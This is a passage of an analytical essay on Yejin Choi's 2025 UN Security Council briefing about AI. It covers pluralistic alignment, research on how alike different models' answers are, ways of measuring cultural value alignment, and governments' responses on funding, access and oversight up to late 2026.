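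A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of people in a country would go ahead, 30% would wait and 20% would give way, then in 1,000 replies the model would answer "go ahead" about 500 times, "wait" about 300 times and "give way" about 200 times. This is useful for trying out a survey before asking real people, but it is a strange way to advise anyone, since each user would get one view more or less at random.

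The forms can conflict, so a developer cannot simply make a model "more pluralistic". Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard training makes models worse at the distributional form. But later training can teach the first form. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views, which would serve both of Choi's aims.

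### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Choi co-wrote, suggests that users would not get much more variety by switching between companies' models. The researchers collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. To compare answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. By this measure, answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

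In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a Stanford re-analysis, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the original paper's evidence that AI models give similar answers. The original paper used answers to unrelated requests as its reference point, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and some words. In the re-analysis, 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original paper had treated as a sign of sameness, even when the two answers expressed different ideas. The original paper's own pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be, so it is unclear whether models are unusually repetitive.

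The river did dominate, accounting for 80.5% of the answers in the new test and 90.2% in the original data. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Changing the prompt is another fix that works, at least for people who know to do it. Jiang and colleagues reply that users should not have to, and they have the better argument, since most people take the first answer they get.

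Their result also matters for Choi's hope that many more people will build AI. They suggest that models may resemble each other because companies share sources of data or train on text that other models generated. In that case, many more people could build AI without adding many new ideas if they distilled their models from the same few large ones.

### Prejudice and human rights

Suppose the parents in the example object because of caste, and most people in the user's society would side with them. A distributional model would then tell most users to give way. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think this makes pluralism dangerous as a main goal. They argue that where bribery is normal, a model that followed local values would help people arrange bribes. They want every model to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and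 lawfulness, with pluralism only once those standards are met. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that people's preferences may be a product of oppression, so they are evidence of what is right but cannot settle it.

Sorensen and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their first form excludes unreasonable answers and allows further limits for safety, and they accept that developers may refuse to steer a model towards hatred. They concede that their third form repeats harmful views if these are common. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge such limits but object that researchers treat them as secondary. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about who sets the minimum and how high it should be.

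Lawfulness is the weakest part of Kazeev and Phan's proposal, because the law may discriminate. They answer that they mean predictable and impartial rules, not every existing statute, but this still gives little protection to a minority that the law predictably treats badly. Human rights are a better candidate for a minimum. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for human rights, so a model that respects these rights need not impose one culture on the rest. Countries still disagree about what the rights require, especially on religion, sexuality and the family. In her text, Choi called for "pluralistic values" without mentioning any minimum, though human rights would have been an easy one to name in a UN body.

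### Measuring value alignment across societies

Choi also asked how to measure whether AI fits the values of different societies. The usual method is to put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of real people. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did this with four models, 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. They scored the gap between a model's answer and the spread of people's answers from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, and then calculated:

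improvement = gap for the plain English question − gap for the adapted question

When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict what a person from a given country would say, the average gap between its answers and the country's fell by 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. Telling it only that the user came from that country reduced the gap by 0.007, and only translating the question increased it slightly. The same model can therefore look well or badly aligned depending on how the researcher asks. Predicting a society's views is also a different skill from giving its members advice they would find sensible.

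In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) checked how steady such results are. They put ten survey questions to twelve models repeatedly, varying the wording and random settings. In 42% of the cases they could score, a model's own answers varied more across these repetitions than the models differed from one another. A friendlier or harsher tone could move a model on a map of world values by as much as the distance between some countries. Every model they could place still fell in the half of the map that favours self-expression.

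Their ratio needs careful interpretation because it also rises when the models all give much the same answer. It shows that researchers cannot yet reliably say which model is closest to which country, but it does not cast doubt on the models' shared leaning. For now, surveys can detect little more than a broad bias. Zhang and colleagues' method, in which people choose between answers to everyday requests, comes closer to what users experience, but it requires thousands of participants in each country.

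Even with better measurement, developers would still have to choose what counts as alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a claim of alignment means little until those making it state how the model should handle disagreement and whose judgements determine success. A health ministry might want a chatbot that explains the range of reasonable views, while a polling company might want one that reproduces the public's answers, so the same model could meet one standard and fail the other.

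## Public investment, wider access and the response of governments

Choi ended her briefing by asking governments and international bodies to fund work such as collecting text in small languages, surveying thousands of people about their values and looking for cheaper ways to train models. Many states at the debate also wanted wider access to AI, though mostly for reasons she had not given, and none of them asked for smaller models.

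### The three requests

Choi first asked governments to fund "high-risk, high-reward science", because markets favour research that makes a profit soon. Companies fund research when they expect to earn the money back, so they have less reason to fund projects that will probably fail or that competitors can copy. This is a good argument for publicly funding AI in languages such as Fijian, which have too few speakers to repay the cost of serving them. It is weaker for smaller AI, because companies with huge training bills already have a reason to look for methods that need less data and compute. The better case for publicly funding that work is that governments can require the results to be published, while a company may keep them secret.

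Second, she asked for shared public infrastructure, meaning datasets, benchmarks and compute. She wanted the datasets to include images and sound as well as text, and the benchmarks to test practical use as well as cultural breadth. Once somebody has paid for a dataset or a benchmark, anyone can copy it. Compute is harder to share because a chip in use by one team is unavailable to others. Somebody has to decide who goes first and keep paying for electricity and repairs.

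A public centre with 1,000 H100 chips would help researchers a great deal, but it would not put a country at the frontier. It could run about sixty projects at once if each were the size of ToolOrchestra, Choi's study of a small model that calls on larger ones. But repeating the main training run of Amazon's Ergo would occupy all its chips for almost five months, if the rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is right.

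Third, she asked for capacity-building through fellowships, training and joint institutes, because the next breakthrough "may come from where we least expect it". But fellowships can lead talented people to leave their home countries permanently. Choi studied in Seoul and made her career in the United States. Kenya's minister for the digital economy told the Council that developing countries supply data and talent but still depend on foreign technology, according to the United Nations transcript of 25 September. Training will help poorer countries more if trainees have equipment to use there, so this request partly depends on the one for shared compute.

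Choi did not specify an amount of money, an institution or a timetable. She also left out weapons, war, loss of control over AI, regulation and treaties, which took up most of the debate. This made her requests easier to accept, since a government can pay for fellowships regardless of its position on treaties. But it gave the Council little to act on, because the Council's powers include peacekeeping and sanctions, not research funding. Choi did not explain why a body responsible for peace should care who trains language models.

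### How access bears on peace

Other speakers did make the connection. President Lee feared that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain, and deepen global inequality. Belarus's foreign minister used the same phrase the next day, but accused the West of building it to gain a military advantage.

According to the United Nations transcript of 24 September, Russia's representative cited an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could take over nearly 40% of the world's jobs, replacing some workers and assisting others. He argued that rich countries are better placed to benefit, so digital inequality will grow, which could cause social tension and new conflicts. The step from inequality to conflict is the weakest, because countries seldom fight over one having better technology than another. The argument probably needs a more direct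 cause, such as mass unemployment in a state that is already fragile.

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He put internet coverage there at 38%, against a world average above 68%, and said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules for information technology. These figures measure the divide but don't establish that it leads to conflict. Attaf was worried about sovereignty, because a country has less control over data it keeps on foreign computers.

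Kenya made the strongest link between the gap in AI expertise and security. Its minister said that countries without their own experts are exposed to espionage and manipulation, which makes the gap "not a question of charity, but one of shared security". This argument does not rely on indirect economic effects, because a government that cannot recognise a fake video of its own president, or find an intruder in its power grid, already has a security problem.

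Guterres said that large models' demand for energy and water, and competition for critical minerals, were creating new tensions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's minister for higher education said that one aim of the war in her country was to seize minerals used in AI equipment. Choi could have argued that smaller AI would ease the competition for minerals, but the effect would probably be small because phones, cars and many other products use the same ones.

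### Where governments disagreed

Somalia and Sierra Leone came closest to Choi's complaint about concentration. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data of African communities, and asked for support for African research and innovation. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled that earlier inventions had brought slavery and slaughter to Africa. The UN press summary *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* reports that he wanted global rules to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Choi had asked only for investment, while Kabba wanted rules as well as technology and training, and did not expect the latter two to restrain the powerful on their own.

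China presented itself as a partner to developing countries. Its vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, promised them 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, the most specific offer in the debate. He supported a central role for the UN and recalled China's proposal for a world organisation for AI cooperation. He also criticised countries that put "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on exports of advanced technology. China has an interest in offering the training, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and would gain if more people abroad learned to use them.

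The United States rejected global rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said his country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He offered instead to export complete packages of American AI technology so that allies and trading partners could build their own "sovereign" systems. Like Choi, he objected to concentration in AI, but he argued that too much regulation encourages it, while she blamed scaling. None of her three requests involves central control, so his objection to international control does not apply to them directly. But he also called concern with "social equity" an ideological fixation, and a government that takes this view is unlikely to pay for AI that serves every community.

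The American offer would quickly give many countries better AI but not much independence, because a system that runs on American chips and models needs American permission to keep running. Chinese open-weight models carry less of this risk, since a country can keep a copy, but it would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

Russia's representative said he could not see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate, and he complained that Western states are overrepresented among its fifteen members. He wanted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons left to specialised bodies open to every country. This position is hard to reconcile with his own warning that unequal access to AI could lead to conflict, because preventing conflict is the Council's job. His point about membership is stronger, since most of the countries with the least access to AI have no vote in the Council.

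Choi's briefing would have suited the General Assembly's meeting on AI the next day better. All 193 members have a vote in the Assembly, and according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, the meeting left military questions aside and dealt with the social, economic and scientific effects of AI.

### Which of Choi's proposals other speakers shared

In the transcripts of all three sittings, no delegation asks for smaller models or for systems that learn from less data. Most speakers had probably written their statements beforehand, but some responded to the briefers. Slovenia's president, for example, ended by discussing Bengio's remarks on transparency and trust. No speaker took up one of Choi's points in the same way.

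Several of her other proposals had close parallels:

- The Maldives asked for shared compute, open data and cheap loans for small island states. Its foreign minister wanted to use them for detailed computer models of the islands, to test the effects of climate change, and for AI tutors where teachers are scarce.
- Chile had promoted Latam-GPT, an open-source model for Latin America that works in several languages.
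- Switzerland presented Apertus, an open model released that month. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, and the Swiss speaker hoped that this would reduce cultural divisions and help to prevent conflict.
- Portugal mentioned a digital fellowship that it runs with the UN.
- Poland's president had just signed a proposal for a national fund for breakthrough technology, the nearest match to Choi's request for high-risk research.

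On 26 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Malta asked states to share expertise and technology, and Thailand asked for technology transfer. None of these speakers said that Choi had influenced them, and the Chilean, Swiss, Portuguese and Polish projects and the UN's own plans had all begun before she spoke. Guterres, who spoke before her, had asked for training, public infrastructure, more diverse data and fair access to computing power. Her requests for infrastructure and capacity-building matched what many governments already wanted, but her distinctive idea, changing the technology so that fewer countries need expensive equipment, found no support.

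### Access for attackers and defenders

Several states had reason to be wary of wider access. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that weapons of mass destruction are hard to acquire and move, whereas AI crosses borders easily. He thought Russia was probably already sharing its battlefield experience of AI with North Korea or Iran. Israel warned of AI in the hands of terrorists. Morocco suggested an approach like Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 to require every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. That approach would be difficult to copy for AI. Unlike a stock of uranium, which a state can guard, an open-weight model cannot be recalled once a company has released it, because anyone can keep a copy.

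On 24 November 2026, fourteen months after Choi's briefing, Guterres told the Council that AI for choosing military targets was within reach of armed groups as well as states, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Criminals could also use cheap open models to automate cyberattacks, and no company could cut off their access.

This objection applies more to some of Choi's proposals than to others. A dataset of spoken Quechua or a test of cultural knowledge is of little use to a hacker. The operators of a public computing centre can check who its users are and stop a suspicious job. The serious risk comes from the research she most wanted. Training a very capable model now requires large data centres, which are one of the few things governments can monitor. If scientists found a way to train one on a few chips, governments would lose this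 means of oversight, and a criminal group could train one unnoticed.

One reply is that concentrating AI in a few hands is dangerous too, as both Bengio and Kabba had warned the Council. If only two or three governments have the strongest systems, everyone else has to trust those governments, and keeping AI from criminals doesn't change that.

Another reply is that defenders need the same tools. Nepal's representative listed gaps in skills and weak institutions among the country's constraints, and both make computer systems harder to protect. Withholding public compute from Kenya would make it harder for the country to train its own defenders, while attackers would still have open models. Ukraine's Sky Fortress system is an example of what defenders can do. According to Lithuania's representative, it uses AI and sound sensors to detect incoming weapons and choose an affordable way to stop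 each one.

The reply about defenders is convincing for most cyberattacks, which a country can survive and learn from. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people and no software update would help. Wider access to ordinary models, data and training is therefore easy to justify, but the case for making the most capable models cheap to build depends on safeguards that Choi did not discuss.

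### What had been done by December 2026

The UN has done most to give countries shared evidence and a place to talk. In August 2025, a month before the briefing, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, according to *AI explained* from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027.

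The panel's findings support what Choi said about concentration. It estimated that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). "Access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit," the panel wrote, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Countries that rely on foreign models and data centres may lose control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit local needs. This supports Somalia's fear of dependence and counts against treating American exports as a full solution. Shortly before the report came out, the US government restricted access to advanced models. It later lifted the restrictions, but they had already prompted calls in India to develop more AI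 at home.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's page for its *Preliminary Report*. Neither body was designed to pay for experiments, computers or fellowships, so they do more to address Choi's question about who should be at the table than to meet her three requests. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's approach makes concentration worse. That could happen if capacity-building mainly taught people to use the leading companies' products.

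Funding has been slower to develop. In the summer of 2025 Guterres published voluntary options for financing AI capacity-building in developing countries, and at the debate he was still asking states to support them. Public compute for poorer countries was still under discussion in November 2026, when Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities create shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. This proposal is very close to Choi's request. The summit's call to action also urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, though Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sum. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should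 be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

At the end of the summit, on 23 November, Guterres called on states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. He suggested that they begin with safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

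His plan is closer to Bengio's briefing than to Choi's because it focuses more on controlling the most capable systems than on helping more people build them. It also needs the countries where those systems are located to take part. If the United States keeps to the position Kratsios took in 2025, the framework will not cover most of the computing power it is meant to govern.
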